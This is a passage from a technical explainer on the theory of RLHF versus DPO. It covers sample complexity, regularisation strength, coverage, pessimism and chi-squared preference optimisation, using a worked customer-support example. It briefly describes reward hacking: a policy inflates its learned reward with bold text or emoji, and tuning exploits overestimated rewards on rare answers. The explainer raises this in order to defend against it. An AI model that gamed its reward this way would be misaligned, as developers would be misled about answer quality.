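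Nika and colleagues expect the difference to be largest in tasks with several steps, such as looking up an order, asking a question and then issuing a refund. The reward might depend on a few features of the outcome, while the policy needs many parameters to represent the long-run value of each action. They extend both bounds to this setting. The bound for two-stage RLHF is still √(d_R/n), while the bound for DPO replaces d_P with the number of parameters describing how often the policy visits each state and action. Their version of DPO requires each action to lead to one predictable next state, which rules out most conversations with customers.

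### Four cases with unlimited data

So far, the chosen reward and policy classes have contained the true reward and the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues study what happens when one or both classes are too small to do so, given unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. They measure performance by the regularised value, which is the expected reward minus the divergence penalty.

An example with three replies shows the mechanism. The assistant can hand the customer over to a person (reward 0), give the right answer (reward 1) or give a wrong answer (reward −5). The reference policy does each a third of the time, and β is 1. These rewards lie outside the running example's range because the effect is hard to see when they are close together. Here, a class is too small if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a small reward model has to give both the same score, and a small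 policy has to give both equally often. The table lists how often the tuned assistant hands over, answers correctly and answers wrongly.

| Reward model | Policy | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 27%, 73%, 0.2% | 27%, 73%, 0.2% |
| Adequate | Too small | 79%, 11%, 11% | 46%, 27%, 27% |
| Too small | Adequate | 46%, 27%, 27% | 27%, 73%, 0.2% |
| Too small | Too small | 46%, 27%, 27% | 46%, 27%, 27% |

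When both classes are adequate, both methods find the regularised optimum, as Shi and colleagues prove in general.

When the policy class is too small but the reward class is not, two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and on some problems strictly better. In the example, the small policy can only choose how often to hand over. An accurate reward model scores answering at −2 on average, so the policy hands over 79% of the time. DPO trains on the same labels, in which people prefer the right answer to a handover 73% of the time and a handover to the wrong answer 99.3% of the time. A reward model can fit the two pairs separately and convert the 99.3% back into a reward difference of 5. DPO has to fit both pairs with one number, so it matches the average rate at which people prefer the handover, which is only 63%. Making the wrong answer ten times worse would barely change that average,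 since the 99.3% could only rise to 100%.

Online DPO, which collects new pairs from the policy during training, doesn't help in this example because the policy keeps giving right and wrong answers equally often. Shi and colleagues also construct a problem where online DPO fails to close the gap.

If the reward class is too small but the policy class is not, the ranking reverses and DPO does better than two-stage RLHF. DPO doesn't fit a separate reward model, so it still finds the regularised optimum. Two-stage RLHF optimises its policy against a reward that scores right and wrong answers the same, so the policy doesn't learn to distinguish them even though it could.

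When both classes are inadequate, the two methods tie if every reward function in one class corresponds to a policy in the other, as in the table. Online DPO can beat both on some problems, because it fits the labels on answers that the current policy gives. If one class can express more than the other, Shi and colleagues find that either method can win, depending on the problem.

It isn't obvious which case describes a real project. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely to be too small, because the optimal policy is a more complicated function than the reward. But they note that OpenAI's InstructGPT used a policy with 175 billion parameters and a reward model with only 6 billion. A reward model that much smaller may well fail to represent distinctions that the policy can represent.

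Nika and colleagues estimate how much is lost when the reward model cannot represent the true reward. If the best linear reward is within 0.05 of the true one for every answer, their bound for two-stage RLHF includes an extra 0.1, twice the company's target gap, that more data cannot remove. For DPO, the extra term is also at most 0.1, and it is at most proportional to β times the divergence between the best log-linear policy and the true regularised optimum. They suggest lowering β as n grows so that this product goes to zero, which works only if the divergence stays bounded. An error in the reward becomes an error 1/β times as large in the log-probabilities, so lowering β may increase the divergence enough to keep the product from shrinking.

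### A sparse reward

Shi and colleagues also argue that two-stage RLHF can need fewer comparisons when d_R equals d_P and both classes are adequate. They construct a task with two tokens, y and t, and the reward

β · (s · ψ(y)) + β · ψ₁(y, t).

ψ stands for a list of d features, ψ₁ is the first of them, and s is a list of d weights of which only k are nonzero. The reward is therefore sparse, meaning that only a few features of the first token matter. The optimal policy for the first token has to fit a different function,

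s · ψ(y) + log(average of exp(ψ₁(y, t)) over the reference policy's choices of t).

The second term is the anticipation from the earlier example. It can involve all d features, so the policy's weights are dense even though the reward's are sparse. Shi and colleagues isolate this effect by fixing the weights for the second token at their true values for both methods.

A method that exploits sparsity in the weights can learn them from far fewer labels, because it mainly has to identify which k of the d features matter. The logarithm of the number of possible choices is at most k log d, and it plays the same role as log N did for a class of N functions. One way to exploit sparsity is to add an ℓ1 penalty to the loss. The penalty is a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes most weights to exactly zero. With this penalty, the mean squared error in predicted reward differences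 is at most of order √(k log d / n), whereas DPO's is at least of order d/n.

These two expressions don't favour reward learning at every n. With constants set to one, d/n exceeds √(k log d / n) only when

n < d² / (k log d).

For d = 10,000 and k = 10, the limit is about 1.09 million comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, DPO's error is at least 0.1 and reward learning's is at most 0.03, so reward learning is more accurate. With ten million, DPO's error is at least 0.001 and reward learning's is at most 0.003, so the theorem no longer shows which method is better.

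The latest version of *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* states DPO's lower bound only for n of order d² or more, a condition that the first version's main theorem did not have. For d = 10,000, this means about 100 million comparisons, which would cost $67 million. The comparison with the ℓ1 method needs n below 1.09 million, so with constants set to one, the theorem does not separate DPO from any computationally feasible reward model at any n. A separation remains for a different estimator, which allows at most k nonzero weights and has an error of order k log d / n. This error is about a hundredth of DPO's, but finding the best 10 features out of 10,000 by exhaustive search means trying about 3 × 10³³ combinations. At 100 million comparisons, DPO's lower bound is also only 0.0001, too small to matter to the company.

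The true difference may still be larger than these theorems establish. In ordinary sparse regression, the ℓ1 method also reaches an error of order k log d / n if the features are not too strongly correlated. But the reward model benefits from sparsity only if its training exploits it. Plain maximum likelihood on d features has an error of order d/n, the same as DPO's lower bound. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), whose DDO-RM method learns the reward first, describe the separation results as stylised and dependent on the chosen classes. They conclude from these results only that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy in some settings.

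### Experiments on small models

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and used an existing harmlessness model, instead of human judgments, as the true reward. To simulate unlimited data for DPO, they trained on exact preference probabilities instead of individual labels. They made the policy weak by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model weak by training only its last block and output layer. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

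As the theory predicts, reinforcement learning did better than online DPO with a weak policy and worse with a weak reward model. When both were weak, a gap remained, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being too weak. When both were adequate, reinforcement learning did better, although the theory predicts a tie, and its advantage grew as the researchers increased the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4. This may be partly because online DPO's objective only approximates the regularised value, even with the PILAF sampler (a scheme for choosing pairs, covered in a later section). The approximation can get worse as rewards grow.

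In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues varied the number of comparisons between 1,000 and 9,000. They trained the same fine-tuned model either with DPO or as a reward model, using labels for which answer was safer or which was better overall. They checked how often the reward model, or the reward implied by DPO's policy, ranked new pairs correctly. For both kinds of label, the reward model pulled ahead of DPO as the number of labels fell. Accuracy on new pairs ranged from roughly 54% to 64% for safety and from roughly 50% to 75% for overall preference, while both methods ranked at least 85% of their training pairs correctly. With so much overfitting, the result may depend heavily on when training stops. The experiment also tested only the ranking of existing answers, while a developer ultimately cares about the answers the policy writes.

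In another small comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested DDO-RM against DPO on Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. DDO-RM uses a reward model to set target probabilities for a list of candidate answers, then trains the policy to match them. Averaged over three seeds, DDO-RM ranked 56.0% of new pairs correctly and DPO ranked 52.4%. DPO was barely better than chance, so it was a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues call the result preliminary and say that a fairer test would compare DDO-RM with reinforcement learning on the same reward model.

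Evidence from larger models also tends to favour two-stage RLHF. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others in which PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, consistently beat DPO on benchmarks after adjustments such as larger batches. In work on choosing comparisons, described in a later section, Google DeepMind found that methods without a reward model were uncompetitive. But such experiments don't isolate the benefit of a separate reward model, because reinforcement learning usually also trains on fresh answers from the policy.

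### Whether a reward model can add information

One objection to a separate reward model is that it can't contain any information about people's preferences that is missing from the comparisons it was trained on, and it may well contain less. Scoring new answers with it adds no information either, because those scores come from the same labels. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) accept this argument and ask why the two-stage procedure nevertheless gives the strongest results in practice.

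"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" examines, in theory and experiment, several explanations for why training a separate reward model can work better than fitting the policy directly. It finds the most support for an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, which means that in many tasks it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. A relatively simple reward model can then learn to judge answers from few comparisons, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies in its class, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward.

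In the running example, the policies that are optimal for some linear reward at a given β form a 50-dimensional subset of the 500-dimensional policy class. Both methods get the same information from each label, but two-stage RLHF uses it to estimate 50 numbers and DPO uses it to estimate 500. The advantage of two-stage RLHF comes from assuming that a simple function describes what people want. If that assumption is wrong, the reward class is too small, and more comparisons won't fix the error.

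This explanation also implies that a separate reward model should lose its advantage when judging a reply is as hard as writing one. For the support assistant, a reviewer can check in seconds whether a reply is polite and quotes the right refund policy, so a separate reward model probably saves labels. It is less likely to save them for replies that diagnose an unusual fault, because the reviewer would have to work out the diagnosis to judge the reply.

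## Choosing how strongly to hold the policy to the reference model

A developer who sets the regularisation strength β high needs fewer comparisons, with the number growing as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², because small errors in the reward model then do little damage. But a high β also keeps the policy further from the answers people like best.

### Why a penalty speeds up learning

Without a penalty, the policy always gives the answer with the highest learned reward. If two answers have true rewards of 0.52 and 0.50, an error of just over 0.02 in the learned difference reverses their order, and the policy loses 0.02 on that prompt. The loss can be almost as large as the error, so the worst-case loss shrinks only as fast as the error, at a rate of √(d_R/n).

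A penalty makes the policy respond gradually. Write Δ for the learned reward minus the true reward of each answer. The learned policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp((r + Δ)/β), which is the same as the optimal policy π_opt reweighted by exp(Δ/β). The error therefore shifts each answer's log-probability by Δ/β, apart from a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. When two distributions are close, the KL divergence between them is about half the variance of the difference in their log-probabilities, here Var(Δ)/(2β²). The regularised gap is β times this divergence, so

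regularised gap ≈ Var(Δ) / (2β).

The loss depends on the square of the error because the regularised objective is strongly concave in the policy. The objective has a single peak and curves downwards in every direction at least as sharply as some fixed parabola, so a small step away from the peak lowers it very little. As β rises, the curvature grows in proportion to β, but the policy's step shrinks in proportion to 1/β. The loss scales with the curvature times the square of the step, so it falls as 1/β.

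In the earlier example, the reference policy gives two answers, with rewards 0.6 and 0.5, equally often. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better one 73.1% of the time. If the reward model estimates the difference in rewards as 0.08 instead of 0.10, the learned policy gives the better answer 69.0% of the time, and the regularised gap is 0.0004. An estimate of 0.09 halves the error and cuts the gap to a quarter, or 0.0001. An error that raises both rewards equally has zero variance and adds nothing to the gap.

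The approximation is accurate only when the errors are small compared with β. Liu (2026) proves in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the gap is at most 3/(4β) times the variance when no error exceeds β/2. Zhao et al. (2024) prove that, for errors of any size, the gap is at most 1/β times the average squared error, where the average is over the answers of a policy that is optimal for some reward between the true and learned rewards.

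If the mean squared error of the learned reward is about d_R/n, the regularised gap is about d_R/(βn), and a gap of ε takes

n ≈ d_R / (βε) comparisons.

For the company's 50 parameters and a target of ε = 0.01, the slow rate d_R/ε² gives 500,000 comparisons, which cost $335,000. The fast rate at β = 0.1 gives 50,000, which cost $33,500.

### Reaching the fast rate with comparisons

Labels control the reward error on the answers that annotators compared, while the gap depends on the error on answers that a tuned policy gives. Zhao and colleagues bridge this difference by collecting labels in two stages:

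1. Annotators compare answers from the reference policy. The developer fits a reward to these labels and computes its regularised optimal policy.
2. Annotators compare answers from this intermediate policy. The developer refits the reward to all the labels and computes the final policy.

The first stage needs enough labels to bring the reward error below β for every answer. No answer is then more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the policy in the bound as under the intermediate policy. Labels on the intermediate policy's answers therefore control the errors that matter for the bound, up to a constant factor.

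With log N for the logarithm of the covering number and D² for their reward-based measure of coverage, the two stages need about

D² · log N / β² and log N / (βε)

comparisons. Both also carry the factor e^B for rewards up to B. Coverage affects only the first stage, whose size barely depends on ε. In the example, log N is about 50, and D² is also about 50 for a linear reward with a well-chosen reference policy. The first stage then takes 250,000 comparisons and the second 50,000, so the figure of 50,000 alone leaves out the cost of coverage. The two-stage method pays off at demanding targets. At ε = 0.001, the total is 750,000 comparisons, while the slow rate would need 50 million even with perfect coverage.

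A developer who can bound only probability ratios gets a weaker guarantee of C · log N/(βε), so a coverage coefficient C of 20 turns 50,000 comparisons into a million. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether two stages can avoid this multiplication. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound proportional to C, which makes the multiplication unavoidable in the worst case when every label concerns answers from the reference policy. They also show that such data need to cover only the optimal policy, not every policy the learner might consider, if the developer lowers the learned reward of uncertain answers. The next section explains that correction and penalties such as the chi-squared divergence. The paper's main theorems assume the learner observes a noisy rating of each answer,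 but the analysis extends to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

The 2024 paper also contains a lower bound for comparisons. On some problems, every method needs at least about

log N / (ε · max{ε, β})

comparisons. For ε below β, this matches the second stage of the upper bound when the reward range is small. The theorem requires β < 1/4 and ε < 1/256, so the company's β qualifies but its target of 0.01 is slightly too loose.

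An argument that Liu uses for multi-step problems shows where the maximum comes from. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and one of them is better by g, but the labels cannot settle which. The safest policy keeps giving both equally often, and its regularised gap is

β · log cosh(g / (2β)),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. This is about g²/(8β) when g is much smaller than β, and about g/2 when g is much larger. Since n comparisons leave differences of order 1/√n undetected, the unavoidable gap is of order 1/(βn) in the first case and 1/√n in the second.

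### Where the fast rate begins

The same formula shows when a project can expect the fast rate. The two rates meet at ε = β, which corresponds to n = d_R/β². The company passes that point after 5,000 comparisons at β = 0.1, but would need 500,000 at β = 0.01.

Three papers from 2026 establish this pattern for problems where the learner observes or knows the rewards, with upper and lower bounds that match or nearly match. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) covers fixed data, with S prompts, A possible answers to each, and no assumption linking the answers' rewards. The learner needs S·A·C/(ε · max{ε, β}) ratings, up to logarithmic factors.

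The lower bounds use a different hard problem for each rate. Under strong regularisation, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every answer, so every misjudged reward adds to the total loss. Under weak regularisation, a third of the answers in the hard problem are tied for best. The regularised optimum divides its probability among the tied answers, which keeps C at about 3, but the learner still has to find good answers among all A candidates. Earlier constructions had a single best answer and did not capture the dependence on A.

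*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses one of A answers in each of T rounds and sees a noisy reward. Its average regularised gap is about A/(βT) when β exceeds √(A/T), and about √(A/T) when β is smaller. In the first case, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log T.

Liu's result covers tasks with several steps. The learner knows the rewards and samples from a simulator to learn how the environment responds. With K combinations of state and action and an effective horizon of H steps, it needs K·H³/(ε · max{ε, β}) samples, and for small enough ε no method can do better. Earlier fast-rate guarantees grew as H⁵, which could cancel the benefit of regularisation on long tasks. In simulations of a small problem with H = 40, the measured gap followed the slow rate and then the fast rate, and stayed within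 a factor of 3.6 of the predicted scaling between 100 and 30 million samples per combination. These samples are not human labels, so an assistant that looks up orders would need them in addition to the comparisons for its reward model.

| Setting | Feedback | Samples needed, up to constants and logarithms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, two stages | Comparisons | D²·log N/β² + log N/(βε) | Zhao and colleagues, 2024 |
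| Single answers, fixed data | Observed rewards | S·A·C/(ε · max{ε, β}) | Ji and colleagues, offline paper |
| Single answers, learning online | Observed rewards | A/(ε · max{ε, β}) | Ji and colleagues, online paper |
| Several steps, simulator | Known rewards | K·H³/(ε · max{ε, β}) | Liu |

The results for observed rewards probably apply to the company's comparisons with only a change of constant. When two rewards differ by at most 1, one comparison gives Fisher information of 0.20 to 0.25 about the difference. Two ratings, each with a noise standard deviation of 1, give 0.5, so a comparison gives 40% to 50% as much information as two ratings. The constant gets much worse when rewards span a wide range.

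Some fast-rate bounds for comparisons are too loose to be useful at a typical β. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses the simplest procedure, greedy sampling, which samples from the policy that is optimal for the current reward estimate without correcting for uncertainty. Its bound for fixed data, in the version that Ji and colleagues list, contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) remove the eluder dimension from the guarantees for online greedy sampling, for both observed rewards and comparisons. Their bound for observed rewards contains e^(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1. They conclude that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than deliberate exploration under strong regularisation, but a worse one under weak regularisation.

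### Reversing the divergence

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the tuned policy's answers and is called reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's answers, so it becomes infinite if the tuned policy drops any answer that the reference policy gives. The optimal policy under forward KL is

π(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / (λ(x) − r(x, y)),

where λ(x) is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Probabilities now depend on reward through a fraction instead of an exponential. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, with rewards 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. Reverse KL leaves the bad answer a probability of 0.005%, and forward KL leaves it 4.8%.

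Forward KL can still lose less reward than reverse KL when the best answer is rare. Under the formula above, each worse answer lowers expected reward by at most β times its probability under the reference policy, so the total loss from the penalty never exceeds β, however rare the best answer is. In an earlier example, the best answer had a 1% chance under the reference policy and the alternative's reward was 0.36 lower. At β = 0.1, reverse KL loses 0.26 in that example and forward KL loses 0.10. The forward KL policy gives the rare answer about 73 times as often as the reference policy does, so an error in that answer's learned reward matters more.

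The theory of forward KL is less complete. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves a slow rate for comparisons. The argument from strong concavity gives a very weak bound here because the curvature of forward KL can be as small as the smallest probability in the reference policy.

In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for observed rewards. They show that if the learned reward never exceeds the true one, the gap is at most 2/β times the average, over the optimal policy's answers, of the squared error times the ratio π_opt/π_ref. Because the error is again squared, the number of ratings needed grows as 1/(βε), but the extra ratio makes that number depend more strongly on coverage. When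 answers have unrelated rewards, C²·S·A/(βε) ratings are needed. A lower bound of S·A/(βε) confirms the rate but leaves open how the number of ratings must depend on coverage. For two answers, they also prove that the slow rate returns when regularisation is weak.

### Several reference models

A company might want its assistant to stay close to two models, such as a general one and one fine-tuned on support conversations. Aminian and colleagues assign each reference model a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and penalise the weighted sum of the policy's divergences from the reference models. They show that this is equivalent to using a single combined reference. For reverse KL, the combined reference gives each answer a probability proportional to the product of the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. For forward KL, the combined probability is the weighted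 average of the models' probabilities.

The choice between averaging two reference models and taking their product matters most for answers that only one of them gives. With equal weights, if one model gives an answer 25% of the time and the other never does, the average gives it 12.5% and the product gives it zero. With the product, a policy tuned under reverse KL can never give that answer, whatever its reward. A developer who adds a reference model to get more variety may therefore lose good answers.

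Once the references are combined, the sample requirements are those of a single reference. For reverse KL and comparisons, Aminian and colleagues prove that the regularised gap shrinks as 1/n. The coverage coefficient of the combined reference is at most the weighted geometric mean of the separate coefficients, so two equally weighted models with coefficients of 4 and 100 give at most 20. The constant in their bound is about 7,000 for rewards between 0 and 1. Including it would raise the company's 50,000 comparisons to about 350 million, so the result supports the scaling but cannot be used to decide how many comparisons to collect.

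### The cost in true reward

The fast rate is for the regularised gap, but users experience the reward without the penalty. With M again for the best policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, that policy's regularised value is its reward minus βM, and π_opt does at least as well by definition. Writing π̂ for the learned policy and rearranging gives

plain gap ≤ regularised gap + βM − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref).

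The last term can only reduce the plain gap, so the plain gap is at most the regularised gap plus βM. If the best policy is 1 nat away, β = 0.1 can by itself reduce true reward by up to 0.1, ten times the target of 0.01. To lower that limit to 0.01, the company has to set β = 0.01, which brings d_R/(βε) back to 500,000.

| β | Comparisons for a regularised gap of 0.01 | Cost | Limit on the loss from the penalty |
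|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | $33,500 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 100,000 | $67,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 250,000 | $167,500 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | $335,000 | 0.01 |

This calculation combines the cited bounds, with constants and coverage set to one. Even the last row guarantees only a plain gap of 0.02, because the two losses add. Reducing their sum to 0.01 would take β = 0.005 and two million comparisons. Liu makes the same point for multi-step problems, where using regularisation only to approximate the unregularised optimum gives the slow rate again. A better analysis could not improve the worst-case rate, because the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues for the plain gap rules out anything faster than √(d_R/n).

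The limit βM often overstates the loss. A distance of one nat corresponds to a best answer that the reference policy gives 37% of the time. If the only alternative has a reward 0.14 lower, the regularised optimum loses 0.042 at β = 0.1, which is about the largest possible loss for a single prompt at that distance. If the alternative is 0.5 lower, the loss is only about 0.006, because the policy rarely gives that answer. The penalty therefore reduces reward most on prompts with many answers slightly worse than the best one, which probably describes most free text.

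Even relative to π_opt, the learned policy's true reward improves at the slow rate. Aminian and colleagues bound the difference in true reward between the two policies by a term of order 1/√n. In the example with rewards 0.6 and 0.5, underestimating the difference between the rewards by 0.02 lowers true reward by 0.0041, and underestimating it by 0.01 lowers true reward by 0.0020. Halving the error halves this loss but reduces the regularised gap to a quarter. The losses shrink differently because the regularised objective is flat at its peak, where true reward is still rising and the penalty exactly offsets the rise.

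When the penalty is very strong, a small regularised gap does not indicate good answers. For single answers with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's own regularised gap is at most 1/(8β). At β = 12.5, the reference policy therefore meets the target of 0.01 without any comparisons. Its answers are no better than before, but the penalty is so strong that changing the policy could barely increase the regularised objective.

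### When to aim for the regularised optimum

The company can decide which gap to use by asking whether it would keep the penalty if it knew the true reward exactly. It might well keep it if the reference model has qualities that the comparisons do not record, such as factual knowledge or varied phrasing. Liu describes the regularised optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that view, β is a judgement about how much the reward should count relative to the prior, and lowering it to reach a higher reward would be a mistake. The regularised gap is then the right measure, and the saving from the fast rate is real. At β = 0.1, going from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons costs another $33,500 and reduces the gap from 0.01 to 0.005.

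If the company would drop the penalty once it knew the true reward, the penalty only protects against errors in the reward model. Zhao and colleagues mention one such error, where a policy raises its learned reward by filling its answers with bold text or emoji. The penalty should therefore weaken as the reward model improves. The best β is √(d_R/(M·n)), which is the earlier DPO formula with d_R in place of d_P. For M = 1, this gives 0.05 at 20,000 comparisons and 0.01 at 500,000. A later section covers a related rule that ties the permitted divergence to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

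A company in this position can gain more by lowering β than by buying more labels. With 50,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the bound on the plain gap is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. Doubling the number of comparisons reduces it only to 0.105. Lowering β to about 0.03 reduces it to 0.063 without new labels, provided that the existing labels also cover the answers the less restrained policy will give.

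## Guarding against answers the comparisons do not cover

A policy tuned with a low β can give answers that the reference policy almost never gives, and the comparisons contain little information about how good those answers are. Suppose the company's reference policy produces all the answers that annotators compare, and offers an unrequested refund in one answer out of 1,000. Then 10,000 pairs contain 20,000 answers and about 20 such offers. Even if the company knew the reward of every other answer exactly, 20 comparisons would leave a standard error of about 0.45 in the reward of a refund offer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 1,600 refund offers. Collecting that many would require 800,000 pairs and cost $536,000.

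The typical error over the compared pairs, √(d_R/n), is only 0.07 for 50 parameters and 10,000 comparisons, but refund offers hardly count towards it.

Tuning makes the problem worse because it favours answers whose rewards are overestimated. If a rare kind of answer has a true reward 0.5 lower than the usual ones, there is about a 1% chance that its estimated reward after 20 comparisons will be at least 0.5 higher than theirs. If the reference policy gives 100 such kinds of answer, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will be overestimated this much.

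### A good fit with a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which maximum likelihood converges but the policy that maximises the estimated reward still fails. The example has one prompt, four possible answers and three features, whose true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. Annotators make n comparisons, of which n − 1 are between answers 1 and 2 and one is between answers 2 and 3.

Answer 3 is better than answer 2 by 1, but answer 2 wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the cap on the weights allows, to about 1.36, because no other label gives information about that weight. The table shows the result for 10,000 comparisons, assuming the second weight is estimated correctly. The last column is explained below.

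| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The policy chooses answer 1 and loses 1.0 compared with answer 4. Yet the typical error in predicted reward differences is only about 0.03, because the model predicts one pair in 10,000 badly. More data of the same kind would reduce this error but would not improve the policy. Zhu and colleagues prove an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

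### Ranking policies by a lower confidence bound

Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. The developer first fits the reward as usual, then forms the set of all weights that are within the error bound of the fitted ones. Each policy's score is the lowest average reward that any weights in this set give it, and the developer picks the policy with the highest score. For a linear reward, the score is

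estimated reward − f · √((φ − u)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − u)).

Here f is the error bound, about √(d_R/n); φ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers; and Σ is the matrix from the earlier section that records which feature differences the comparisons cover. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the formula subtracts a fixed vector u from φ. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as u.

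In the example, f is about 0.017 with constants set to one, and answer 3 can serve as u. The square root is about 100 for answers 1 and 2, which depend on the single comparison, and about 1 for answer 4. The penalty is therefore 1.73 for answers 1 and 2 and 0.017 for answer 4, and the policy correctly chooses answer 4.

The guarantee holds because, with high probability, no policy's score exceeds its true value. The chosen policy scores at least as high as the best policy, so its true value is at least the best policy's score. It is therefore worse than the best policy by at most the gap between the best policy's true value and score. That gap depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's answers.

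For a short list of answers with observed ratings, Ji and colleagues use a simpler penalty of √(4 log(2SA/δ)/N), where N is the number of times the answer was rated. With one prompt (S = 1), 1,000 answers (A = 1,000) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), an answer rated 20 times loses 1.46, which is more than the whole reward scale, while one rated 10,000 times loses 0.07.

Neither formula applies directly to a neural network that learns its own features. Zhu and colleagues point to approximations from other areas of reinforcement learning, and regard InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original model as a rough form of pessimism.

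### Covering one policy or all of them

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage by the average of π/π_ref over answers drawn from a policy π. This average, called C in the rest of this section, is never larger than the coverage coefficient defined earlier, which is the largest such ratio. A method needs only single-policy coverage if the number of samples it needs grows with C for the policy it has to match, and all-policy coverage if that number grows with the largest C of any policy it might choose.

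Learning can cost hundreds of times more under all-policy coverage than under single-policy coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives a good standard reply to a prompt half the time. A policy that always gives this reply has C = 2, while a policy that always offers a refund has C = 1,000. With constants set to one, reaching a gap of 0.05 takes 20,000 · C comparisons. Matching the standard reply then takes 40,000 comparisons ($26,800) under single-policy coverage and 20 million ($13.4 million) under all-policy coverage.

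| Method | Gap bounded | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising the plain estimate, DPO, or two-stage RLHF with a KL penalty | Plain | All policies |
| Zhao and colleagues' two rounds of labels (2024) | Regularised | All policies |
| Greedy sampling | Regularised | None, but with a factor of e^(1/β) |
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood for linear rewards | Plain | Best policy |
| KL penalty with a pessimistic reward | Regularised | Best policy |
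| Chi-squared preference optimisation | Plain | Best policy |

Single-policy coverage guarantees only that the tuned policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, including the reference policy. It doesn't help a developer find an excellent answer that is missing from the data.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

A KL penalty rules out little, since the earlier limit on the probability ratio, e^(1/β), is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In the earlier example, a rare kind of answer is 0.5 worse than the usual ones but looks 0.5 better. Tuning at β = 0.1 raises its probability from 0.1% to 13%. The policy appears to gain 0.065 in reward, which exceeds the KL penalty of 0.051. In truth it loses 0.065, which is more than the company's target gap of 0.05.

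The KL penalty is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the error in an answer's estimated reward grows roughly with the ratio's square root. The chi-squared divergence grows faster. It is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's answers, which equals (C − 1)/2. For the same change in policy, the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1 would be 0.82.

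*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out that the two divergences are almost equal when the tuned policy stays close to the reference, but confirms that KL is worse in the worst case. The choice of penalty therefore matters mainly when tuning moves the policy far from the reference.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues turn the stronger penalty into a small change to DPO, called chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). Its loss is

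−log σ( β φ(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β φ(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses log z alone. χPO also clips the difference inside σ to at most twice the reward range in either direction. χPO's φ is the derivative of the function that defines the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences, so the loss follows from the same substitution as DPO's. The KL term is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can set an answer's probability to zero, and the reward can't then be recovered from the policy.

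At β = 0.1, χPO expresses a reward 1 higher than a typical answer's by making the answer only about 9 times as likely, instead of 22,000 times. In the example, the rare answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.45% instead of to 13%, and the loss is 0.002 instead of 0.065.

The chi-squared penalty suits this purpose because it tracks the possible error in the learned reward. Let e² be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers, which is about d_R/n for the company. The average error on a tuned policy's answers is the average over the reference policy's answers of the error times π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most e√C. For any β, in turn,

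e√C ≤ βC/2 + e²/(2β).

The first term on the right is the chi-squared penalty, apart from a constant β/2. Whichever policy the training picks, the penalty therefore cancels the part of the error that grows with C. The resulting guarantee, up to constants, is

plain gap ≤ e√C + βC + e²/β,

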